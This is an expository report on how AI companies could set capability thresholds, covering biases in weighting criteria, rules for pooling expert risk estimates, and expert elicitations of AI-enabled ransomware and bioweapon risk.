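The top criterion's weight differs by about .19 between swing weighting and the best-worst method. If a change of method raised the harm weight in the worked example by that much, from .50 to .69, the early threshold would rank first. The comparison leaves out 62 of the 146 students, whose most or least important criterion changed with the method.

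The starting point is different in trade-off questions, such as how large a cut in rent would be as good as moving from the longest commute to the shortest. People tend to begin at the worst level of the criterion they are adjusting and move too little. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people in six European countries such questions about apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. Participants' most important criterion received an average weight of .592 when they used it as the reference for the comparisons, and .553 when they used their least important criterion instead. A shift of .04 would change nothing in the worked example. But for one participant, the weight of the middle criterion differed by .66 between the two procedures, so a small average difference over hundreds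 of people is a poor guide to how much the weights from a panel of eight could shift.

Comparisons of other methods give mixed results. Marttunen and colleagues report that Fischer found higher weights for the most important criterion with trade-off questions than with swing weighting or direct rating, but that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found no difference between these methods. AHP usually spreads the weights more widely, but its 9-point scale limits any one criterion's weight to .75 with four criteria and .50 with ten. Someone who thought harm avoided deserved a weight of .80 could not assign it in the worked example.

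Which method is right is difficult to say because there is usually no true weight to compare with the answers. Rezaei got around this in one experiment by using a visual estimation problem with a known solution. With both SMART and swing weighting, people overstated the small items and understated the large ones. If people make the same error with values, swing weighting would give too little weight to whatever the group cares about most, which for a biological threshold is probably harm. But judging sizes on a screen is different from deciding how much a life matters. Sun and colleagues note that people often construct their preferences while answering the questions, in which case the method partly creates the preferences it records.

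Range insensitivity and splitting bias are easier to call mistakes. A person who gives 1,000 deaths and 500 deaths the same weight, while claiming to value every life equally, has contradicted themselves. When swing weighting and trade-off questions produce different weights, each set of answers may be consistent. A company can then report both sets of weights and check whether they lead to the same threshold.

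### Labels, proxies and motivated weighting

People also respond to how a criterion sounds. In Marttunen and colleagues' cases, environmental criteria had an average weight of .38, compared with .22 for economic ones. Social criteria also outweighed economic ones, by .29 to .21. Some people refuse on principle to trade certain values for money, and others may hesitate to rank a respectable-sounding goal below a commercial one. But many participants may have cared more about nature than money, and in some cases the options differed little in cost. In one case, a low weight on economic criteria put the most expensive option first, which surprised two stakeholders.

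A similar problem arises with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about. In a 1987 experiment by Fischer and colleagues on pollution control, participants gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the illness it caused. AI companies rely heavily on proxies. If a company described harm avoided as a reduction in a model's score on a virology test, its panel would have to work out how many deaths that reduction would prevent, and might treat a large fall in the score as a large gain in safety. It would be better for experts to estimate the deaths prevented first, and for the panel to weight those.

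People with a stake in the result may also skew the weights towards the result they prefer, knowingly or not. In 2015, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt called for experiments on these motivational biases. The experiments on ranges and anchoring can't reveal much about them, because a student choosing a hypothetical bus route gains nothing from any answer. Marttunen and colleagues observe that stakeholders' preferences usually follow the mission of the organisation they represent, and that few of the participants in their cases would have had to pay for the projects. This may have contributed to the low weights on economic criteria, though the data can't separate self-interest from conviction. An AI company would often have the opposite incentive, because it pays for the safeguards while outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

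The worked example shows how much someone with a stake in the result could change it by influencing the weights. A biosecurity lead who wanted the early threshold could get it by persuading the group to halve the points on every criterion except harm. That would raise the weight on harm to .67 and put the early threshold ahead by 71.7 to 70. A product manager who wanted the late threshold would have more trouble. Even if the group raised legitimate use from 50 points to 100, raised low cost from 20 to 60 and dropped reliable measurement, the late threshold would only tie with the middle one.

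The product manager could help the late threshold more by changing the list of criteria. Suppose the group split legitimate use into medicine, agriculture, teaching, basic research and public health, and gave each of the five the 50 points it had given to the whole. The late threshold would then win by 67.5 to 65. Each addition would sound reasonable, and nobody would have to argue that research matters more than lives, so a reviewer should look at who proposed the criteria as well as who weighted them. A company can also make fine adjustments to the weights harder by settling them before anyone calculates the totals. Participants would still need to see the range on each criterion, and an experienced one might guess which threshold a given weight would favor.

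### Corrections

The simplest improvement is to stop asking how important each criterion is. Fischer's results suggest that replacing direct ratings with swing weights removes over half of the range error, and trade-off questions may remove a little more. Showing people the actual ranges and teaching them why these matter also helps. Weber and Borcherding surveyed the evidence in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (1993) and, according to Monat, advised analysts against methods based on judgements of importance.

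Monat disagrees and would change the scales instead. If people have a settled idea of how much price matters, he argues, analysts should let them use it and fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the decision-maker can realistically imagine. For televisions costing between $5,050 and $5,200, the scale might run from $4,000 to $6,000, so the small difference in price produces a small difference in scores. Fixed scales also keep the weights valid when someone adds an option. But somebody still has to choose the ends, which is harder for pandemics than for televisions. If the scale for harm avoided ran up to a billion deaths, a threshold that saved 1,000 more people than another would score almost the same, and a settled belief that safety deserves half the weight would barely affect the choice between them.

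Splitting bias is harder to remove. Marttunen and colleagues report that it persisted in experiments where researchers told participants to avoid it. Hämäläinen and Alaja tested both instruction and training, and noticed that some students just adjusted their numbers to make the bias disappear, which would make them look unbiased without having thought any harder about the lake. Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest giving every branch a similar number of parts. Other analysts have hidden the parts until participants had weighted the main criteria. A facilitator can also add up the weights on related parts and ask whether the group stands by the total. In the example, the facilitator would ask whether harm deserves 210 points when the other criteria together have 100.

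Jacobi and Hobbs use a statistical model to estimate how strongly equal weights influenced the answers, then correct for that influence. The corrected weights could be a useful check, but they would be an awkward basis for a published threshold because nobody had stated them. The group could avoid this problem by reviewing the corrected weights and deciding whether to adopt them.

Most of the tested corrections for anchoring involve asking from both ends. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a procedure that combined both reference criteria gave the top criterion a weight of .581, between the .592 and .553 that the one-sided procedures produced. The combined result depends less on where the questions begin. It is unknown whether it is closer to what people really value, because two opposite errors cancel out only if they are about the same size.

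The case for the best-worst method has a similar gap. In the 2022 experiment, it gave the most important criterion a larger weight than SMART or swing weighting did. Rezaei and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of less bias, on the theory that the other two methods understate that criterion. But a method could also produce a larger top weight by exaggerating differences. Jafar Rezaei invented the best-worst method and co-wrote all three of the studies here that favour two-sided comparisons, so an independent test would help. In the meantime, a company could ask its swing questions from both ends and discuss any large differences between the answers further.

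### When errors in the weights leave the choice unchanged

Bad weights leave many decisions unchanged. Monat considers range insensitivity a serious problem but accepts that it often has no effect on the final choice. If one option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, no set of positive weights can rank the worse option higher.

Analysts can extend this reasoning to options that involve real trade-offs. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, review methods that accept incomplete judgements, such as a ranking or a range of possible weights, and look for options that lose under every set of weights consistent with them. Suppose the group can agree only that harm avoided matters at least as much as legitimate use, which matters at least as much as reliable measurement, which matters at least as much as low cost. It is enough to check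 the four most extreme sets of weights that fit this ranking:

| Weights on harm, use, measurement and cost | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 50 | 76.7 | 33.3 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 37.5 | 70 | 50 |

Every other set of weights that fits the ranking is a weighted average of these four. The middle threshold scores higher than the late one under all four, so the company can reject the late threshold without agreeing on exact weights. Equalising and anchoring biases can't change this result as long as the order of the criteria stays the same.

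The ranking alone doesn't settle the choice between the early and middle thresholds, because the early one scores higher if harm avoided has nearly all the weight. But if the group also judges that harm avoided deserves less than five-eighths of the total weight, the middle threshold scores higher however the group divides the rest.

Both conclusions depend on the scores and on having the right criteria. The ranking of the swings can also change. If a revised estimate reduced the difference in deaths between the thresholds from 1,000 to 400, the weight on harm avoided should drop to 40 points, below the 50 for legitimate use. The group would then have to check again whether it could still reject the late threshold.

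## How should the estimates of several experts be combined?

The scores in an MCDA model depend on factual estimates, such as how many deaths a threshold would prevent, and experts may disagree about these by a factor of ten or more. Unlike value judgements, these estimates can be tested against events, so a company can check which experts have been accurate before and which ways of combining their answers have worked.

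### Pooling rules

Suppose a company won't release a model if the chance that it leads to a major attack within a year is above 2 percent. Three experts put the chance at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 3.7 percent and the median is 1 percent. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability, which is about 1.03 percent. The company must hold the model back if it uses the arithmetic mean, but may release it if it uses either of the other two methods.

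Like expected utility, the arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest estimate. If the third expert said 4 percent instead of 10, the mean would fall to 1.7 percent and the model would pass. The median would stay at 1 percent even if that expert said 50 percent, which protects the result from a careless answer but also ignores an expert who knows something the others don't. The geometric mean of odds would rise to 2.1 percent, just over the limit, if the third expert said 50 percent. But a single estimate of zero brings it to zero however worried the other experts are, so an employee who wanted the model released could exploit this method by answering zero.

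There are good arguments for both means. If one of the three experts is right and the company has no idea which, each estimate has a one-in-three chance of being the true one, so the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose a test result multiplies every expert's odds by five. Updating the three estimates and then averaging them gives 13.7 percent, while updating the original arithmetic mean of 3.7 percent gives 16.1 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.9 percent in either order. But consistency doesn't make it accurate, and for a safety limit it seems more important that one credible high estimate can be enough to cause alarm. A company could use the arithmetic mean for that reason, as long as it chooses the rule before it sees the estimates and publishes them individually, since three experts who all said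 3.7 percent would produce the same mean.

Experts usually give a range as well as a best guess, and people often combine the ranges badly by averaging their ends. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 percent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the experts' probability distributions instead keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, use this example and call averaging the ends "a very common and rather severe mistake". Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 studies, the ranges produced by averaging the ends fitted the true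 answers so badly that a standard test would reject them at the 5 percent level.

Averaging experts' best guesses is also less accurate than combining their distributions and then taking the median. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically produced an error 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions.

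### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

A company can also change how the experts arrive at their estimates. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts never meet. Each reads the same briefing and privately sends a facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until the estimates stop changing or they have completed the planned rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds and harder for a senior colleague to dominate. But a three-round study typically takes three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*), and an AI company may release a new model in that time.

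Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. In twelve studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of estimates from people who hadn't interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, so the benefit may come from using any careful procedure.

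The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter version of Delphi in which experts talk to one another. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The facilitator then shows everyone's answers to the group, which discusses why they differ in order to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. The experts don't have to agree. Each then makes a second estimate in private, and the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights.

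Clearing up misunderstandings is valuable because even specialists misread questions. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had to exclude two cybersecurity experts for this reason after an IDEA workshop, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They found that pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and that the round of discussion and revision improved both.

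In the Sheffield method, SHELF, the experts agree on a single answer as a group. Each expert first privately gives a plausible range, a median and the upper and lower quartiles, which together with the median divide their probability into four equal parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. After discussing them, the experts agree on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets them reach a joint answer without giving up their own opinions. The facilitator records the reasons for the group's answer.

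SHELF avoids the need for a pooling formula by having the group agree on a curve through discussion, but a confident speaker may have more influence there than the evidence warrants. An outsider reading the agreed curve also can't tell how far apart the experts remained. A regulator would want to know if one expert still believed the risk was 0.1 percent and another 10 percent. IDEA suits a contested threshold better because it preserves the final individual estimates, so others can recombine them under a different rule.

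### Reputation as a guide to accuracy

Delphi and IDEA usually weight every expert equally in the final average. An alternative is to give the most respected experts more weight. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether such experts perform better, with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. At six workshops, participants rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field.

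Workshop participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their peers' ratings of them ranged from .68 to .94, even in workshops where most participants knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. But none of the correlations between peer ratings and accuracy was statistically significant. Reputation may still be informative, since better-regarded people tended to be closer to the truth after discussion in four of the six workshops, and groups of 13 to 25 are too small to rule out a moderate relationship. But a company would have little evidence to justify giving a famous biologist double weight.

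Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. In five, the group's average after discussion was about as good as, or better than, the estimate of its most highly regarded member. This comparison favours the group, because that member's estimate was made before the discussion.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Besides the study's own questions, experts answer around ten "seed" questions from their field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question, they give a median, a value they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below (the 5th percentile), and a value they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding (the 95th percentile).

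The calibration score compares these probabilities with what happened. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between it and the median, 45 percent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 percent above that. If p stands for these expected shares and s for the shares observed on n seed questions, the mismatch is

D = 2n × Σ s × ln(s / p)

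The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Analysts approximate it using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Nane and Cooke (2024) acknowledge in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that this approximation is poor with few questions and picks up only large differences between experts.

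The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with a flat distribution covering everyone's answers. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90 percent range. The analyst multiplies the calibration and information scores to get the expert's weight, but sets the weight to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The table shows three invented experts, with ten seed questions and a cut-off of .05.

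| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | .68 | 0.8 | .544 | .82 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | .10 | 1.2 | .120 | .18 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | .002 | 2.4 | .004 | 0 |

Expert C has three times A's information score but gets zero weight, because six of the ten true answers fell outside C's ranges. If A, B and C had estimated the risk of an attack at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the weighted average would be 0.26 percent. If A and C had swapped estimates, it would be 8.4 percent. With a limit of 2 percent, whether the company could release the model would depend on how each expert did on the seed questions.

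Narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration in real studies either, because calibration scores vary far more than narrowness does. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study in which nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species had done in the Great Lakes. Their calibration scores ran from .45 down to about one in a billion, and the model gave all the weight to two of them. Across 33 studies, 233 of 320 experts scored below .05, mostly well below.

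The cut-off exists because, without one, experts might improve their expected weight by giving answers they don't believe. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't specify its level, so analysts normally choose the level that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions. This can eliminate almost all the experts. In 15 of the 33 studies, the version of the model that gives each expert the same weight on every question relied on a single person. Colson and Cooke explain that adding a second expert often just makes the combined estimate worse than the best expert's own. That may be true, but an AI company would struggle to persuade the public that it had consulted ten experts if nine had no influence on the estimate.

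Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme gives experts an incentive to be honest on each individual question. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, answered that rewarding single answers and finding well-calibrated experts are different goals. He compared two weather forecasters who give the same mix of probabilities over 1,000 days. For the first, it rains on 5 percent of the days given a 5 percent chance, 15 percent of those given 15 percent, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50 percent and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster does better on a common question-by-question score, even though the percentages are badly wrong. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might also prefer the second, but a company comparing a probability with a fixed limit has reason to care about calibration because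 it needs the number itself to be right.

### Tests of performance weighting

Cooke's model beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies, but this proves little because the comparison used the same seed questions that the analysts had used to set the weights. A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and others to check them.

Clemen tested performance weights by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke replied that this test is biased, because experts who did badly on the removed question gain weight just when the weights are used to predict its answer.

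Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 percent and another at 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, a simple weighting rule gives them equal weight and forecasts 50 percent. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for tails drops to 32 percent. The model then appears bad at predicting the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32 percent.

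Cooke instead divided the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at .0012, but that assumes the comparisons are independent, and each study supplied two of them with the same experts. Performance weights did better in both comparisons in nine studies, did worse in both in two, and did better in one of the two in the other two studies. This is good evidence, though weaker than his figure suggests.

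For their larger test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 percent of each study's seed questions and checked them on the remaining 20 percent, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, however, found no significant difference in 40 older studies, though they removed questions one at a time, as Clemen had, and Colson and Cooke also question their calculations. Cooke co-wrote both favourable reviews of his own method, but other researchers wrote the computer code for the main test and had reached a similar result with it themselves.

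"Better" in these tests means a higher product of calibration and information. On new questions, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, with average calibration scores of .43 and .54 in the 49 studies. Both scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated source would average .5. Performance weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges, with about twice the information score in the earlier 33 studies. Narrower ranges are useful for many decisions, but a company checking whether the top of the plausible range exceeds a safety limit may prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that misses it slightly more often.

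The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights 560 times, leaving out a different set of three questions each time. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions remained. They concluded that such tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study. If a company's threshold depended on weights like these, critics could fairly ask whether different seed questions would have changed it.

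The differences between experts seem to be real. To check whether some had just been lucky, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of the panel's answers. If skill didn't matter, the real panel's average calibration should have been in the top 5 percent of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They estimated that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

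A company could report the result under both equal and performance weights. Equal weights are the safer default for a limit on catastrophic risk, because they don't depend on the choice of seed questions and tend to give wider ranges. If performance weights lead to a different threshold, the company should find out which expert's estimates cause the difference and examine that expert's reasons.

### Shared errors

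Averaging improves accuracy by letting mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. It doesn't help when everybody makes the same mistake. If the errors of n experts are equally large on average and have a correlation of r between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of .5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two.

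Experts on a panel can share much of their error. For the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke calculated where each true answer fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation in these positions, while differences between experts explained less than 2 percent. On one question, the true answer was at or above the 95th percentile of the distributions given by 18 of the 20 experts. Some shared error is expected, because well-calibrated experts with the same information would all be surprised by the same answers. But agreement among 18 experts may therefore add little to the opinion of one.

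AI experts may share even more, since many read the same test results, rely on the same few accounts of how attackers work, and have worked for the same handful of companies. Discussion may make their estimates more correlated still, which is one reason to collect private estimates first. None of the pooling rules can correct a mistaken assumption that everyone on the panel shares. A company would do better to recruit people who rely on different evidence, such as a police investigator and a laboratory technician as well as AI researchers, and to ask each what would have to be true for the group to be badly wrong.

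Seed questions can expose some shared errors, such as overconfidence across a whole panel. Colson and Cooke found that about a fifth of the 33 studies had no expert with a calibration score above .05. Reweighting the members of such a panel is unlikely to fix the estimate, so it is better to widen the range or find other experts.

### Seed questions for unprecedented harms

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field, closely resembles the study's question, and has an answer that the experts can't look up but the analyst will have in time. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable. Colson and Cooke report that experts answer them no better than other people do, and that scores on them don't predict experts' performance in their own field. Analysts often use unpublished data or official reports that are about to appear. In the Great Lakes study, the seed questions covered that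 year's fish catches and spending on sport fishing, which government agencies published later.

Seed questions can't cover deaths in past AI-assisted pandemics, because there have been none. Murray and colleagues point out that some AI risks, such as losing control of a system, are unprecedented by definition. But some parts of a risk estimate are closely related to quantities that can be measured. Before a laboratory releases its results, experts could predict how many novices will complete a difficult procedure with an AI model's help, or how often a new model will succeed at a simulated cyberattack. Lorenz and Fritz use success rates on cybersecurity tests in this way, to check estimates of risks that nobody can observe directly. They treat failure on such questions as disqualifying but don't take success as proof that the other estimates are right.

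That caution matters because skill may not carry over from one part of the estimate to another. Someone who predicts test scores well may know little about whether criminals would bother to use the model, and a single set of weights would give that person influence over both estimates. A company could use separate panels and seed questions for the model's abilities, the attackers' behaviour and the resulting damage. This would require many more seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues say that finding good ones takes deep knowledge of the subject.

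Seed questions also can't show whether experts are good at judging very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and none of them happens. If the expert is right, the probability of no events is about 90 percent. If the true chance is ten times higher, the probability of no events is still 37 percent, so even a hundred questions would barely distinguish a good estimate from one that is far too low. It is easier to test experts on how often the more common steps toward a catastrophe happen, such as an attacker getting past a particular safeguard, and to calculate the small probability from their estimates of those steps.

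Estimates of what people would choose to do are the hardest to test. Colson and Cooke note that there may be no expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. One example is the number of groups that would attempt a biological attack if a capable model were available. There are few past attempts to learn from, and those groups didn't have the model. For estimates like this, a company can more easily defend weighting its experts equally and giving a wide range than weighting them by how well they predicted something else.

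## What have expert elicitations of AI risk produced?

Few panels have estimated AI risk with these methods, and most have studied cyberattacks, where tests are plentiful and losses can be measured in dollars. SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety policies, has gone furthest. It has tried to link a model's score on a test to the damage criminals would do with that model. A company needs this link to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold.

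### A pilot study on malware

SaferAI began with a two-hour online workshop about one step in an attack on a large corporation. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and install working malware once it had tricked its way into the company's systems. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25 percent without AI. The experts then estimated the chance with AI for each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, assuming that task was the hardest one the group's AI model could solve. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest of these tasks and five and a half hours for the hardest.

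Seven experts finished, and the researchers dropped two who had misread the question. For the easiest task, the remaining five gave final answers between 25.5 and 28 percent. For the hardest, three gave 70, 70 and 75 percent, and the other two gave 38. The average is 58 percent, more than ten points from any of their answers.

The three high estimates came from one discussion group and the two low ones from the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought that real malware work is messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to get good results from a model. Part of the gap was already present in the experts' private first estimates for the second task, which were 35 to 55 percent in the first group and 27 and 30 percent in the second. Discussion also had an effect,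 since one expert in the second group wrote that it had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network. Five experts are too few to tell how much of the gap came from the makeup of the groups and how much from their discussions.

The disagreement would matter a great deal for a threshold. For example, a company might want stronger safeguards once a model raises the chance of success to 50 percent. The first group's estimates pass that level at the fourth task, the average of all five experts passes it at the fifth, and the second group's estimates never reach it. More puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without a model's help, because they would directly test whether skill at puzzles carries over to such tasks.

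### From a test score to a capability threshold

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from one step to whole attacks. Its method has six steps. Analysts choose a set of representative attacks, then break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every stage succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They estimate those values for a world without useful AI. Next they pick tests that could indicate how much a model would help attackers, and ask experts how each value would change at different scores. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation that draws many random samples from the experts' ranges. The result should support a claim such as "above this score, we are 90 percent confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year", which a company or regulator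 can compare with a risk threshold.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. They used a human panel for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because of the workload. That model has ten uncertain quantities, and each expert had to estimate all ten at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 questions. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts gave a best guess and a range for each question, then went through all 50 again after a workshop. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed.

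The calculation without AI starts with ten skilled criminal groups that each attempt 200 attacks a year. An attack has nine stages that can fail, with success rates from 50 to 90 percent, and multiplying them gives a 6.4 percent chance that the whole attack works. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. Only about 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, so the average ransom adds just $165,000. Expected damage is therefore

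10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

or about $51,000 per attempt.

The experts estimated how many groups would attack, and how often, if the groups had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from BountyBench, a test built from 40 real software vulnerabilities. The first two columns below show the panel's average first-round estimates, which Lorenz and Fritz later published. The damage figures follow from these estimates, assuming the chance of success and the cost of each attack stay the same.

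| Hardest task the model can solve | Groups | Attempts per group | Damage a year | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 200 | $102 million | |
| Easiest of the five | 22 | 354 | $399 million | $296 million |
| Hardest of the five | 52 | 524 | $1,395 million | $1,293 million |

This calculation leaves out the larger ransoms the panel expected from more capable models, and it multiplies averages, whereas the study sampled from each expert's full ranges. It still shows how a threshold would emerge. If a regulator allowed AI to add at most $500 million a year to this kind of crime, a model that could solve only the easiest task would be within the limit, and one that could solve the hardest would be far over it. The company would do the same calculation for the three tasks in between and set its capability threshold at the easiest task whose estimate exceeded $500 million.

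The threshold depends on how the company summarises its experts' estimates. After discussion, the experts' median estimates for the hardest task were 30 groups and 400 attempts, which would add $512 million a year. With those figures, the threshold would probably move up to the hardest task. If the limit were $1 billion, the first-round averages would still produce a threshold, but the final medians would not. Some experts may have lowered their estimates after the workshop, so the choice between averages and medians may not explain the whole difference.

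The same figures could be used as harm scores in MCDA. If safeguards remove all the added damage once they start, a threshold at the easiest task would leave society exposed to less than $296 million a year of extra damage, while one at the hardest would leave it exposed to as much as $1.3 billion a year. The group would consider this difference of about $1 billion when setting the swing weight for harm avoided.

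The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, and the disagreement over those quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't go above 1, but the least certain inputs are still the ones that can multiply the total. Some experts also showed signs of fatigue or confusion. One gave a value a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

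The risk model assumes that criminals have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities and leaves out any improvement in defences, and both choices raise the estimate. It also covers only one narrow type of attack, which makes the estimate lower than the risk from all attacks, which a company would want to know when deciding on a release. The highest level of ability on the scale was hypothetical when the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025. It probably no longer is, because six months later new models were completing the 32-step simulated attack in Anterola and colleagues' proposal. The panel gave no estimates for abilities beyond that level.

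Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right, but of the studies here, theirs comes closest to what a company would need. A new panel could keep the study's structure, replace the tests with harder ones and update the baseline.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar structure for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal information or money. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. For example, the chance that an employee clicks on a link might depend on how convincing the message is, which depends on the AI model that wrote it. When a new test result or crime report comes in, analysts update one part of the network and the change carries through to the estimate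 of harm. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be numerical so that people can tell when a model is approaching one, but they don't propose a specific threshold.

Reported incidents could replace some of the guesswork. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The more sceptical group in the malware pilot thought that using a model effectively is a rare skill, and the first case is evidence against that view. It can't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar criminals tried and failed.

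### Biological weapons

Panels on biological risk have much less data because there have been few attacks, although Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the baseline. They also describe work by Righetti and Halstead, who take a hypothetical experimental result, such as AI raising the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. A company could run the experiment and look up the risk corresponding to its result.

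In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, published the largest elicitation on this question. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

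These answers contain everything a threshold needs: an ability that testers can measure, the harm expected at that level of ability, and how much safeguards would reduce that harm. An increase in annual risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and the safeguards would prevent at least 1,100 of them. If a regulator set the limit at 1 percent a year, matching the virologists would be a natural capability threshold.

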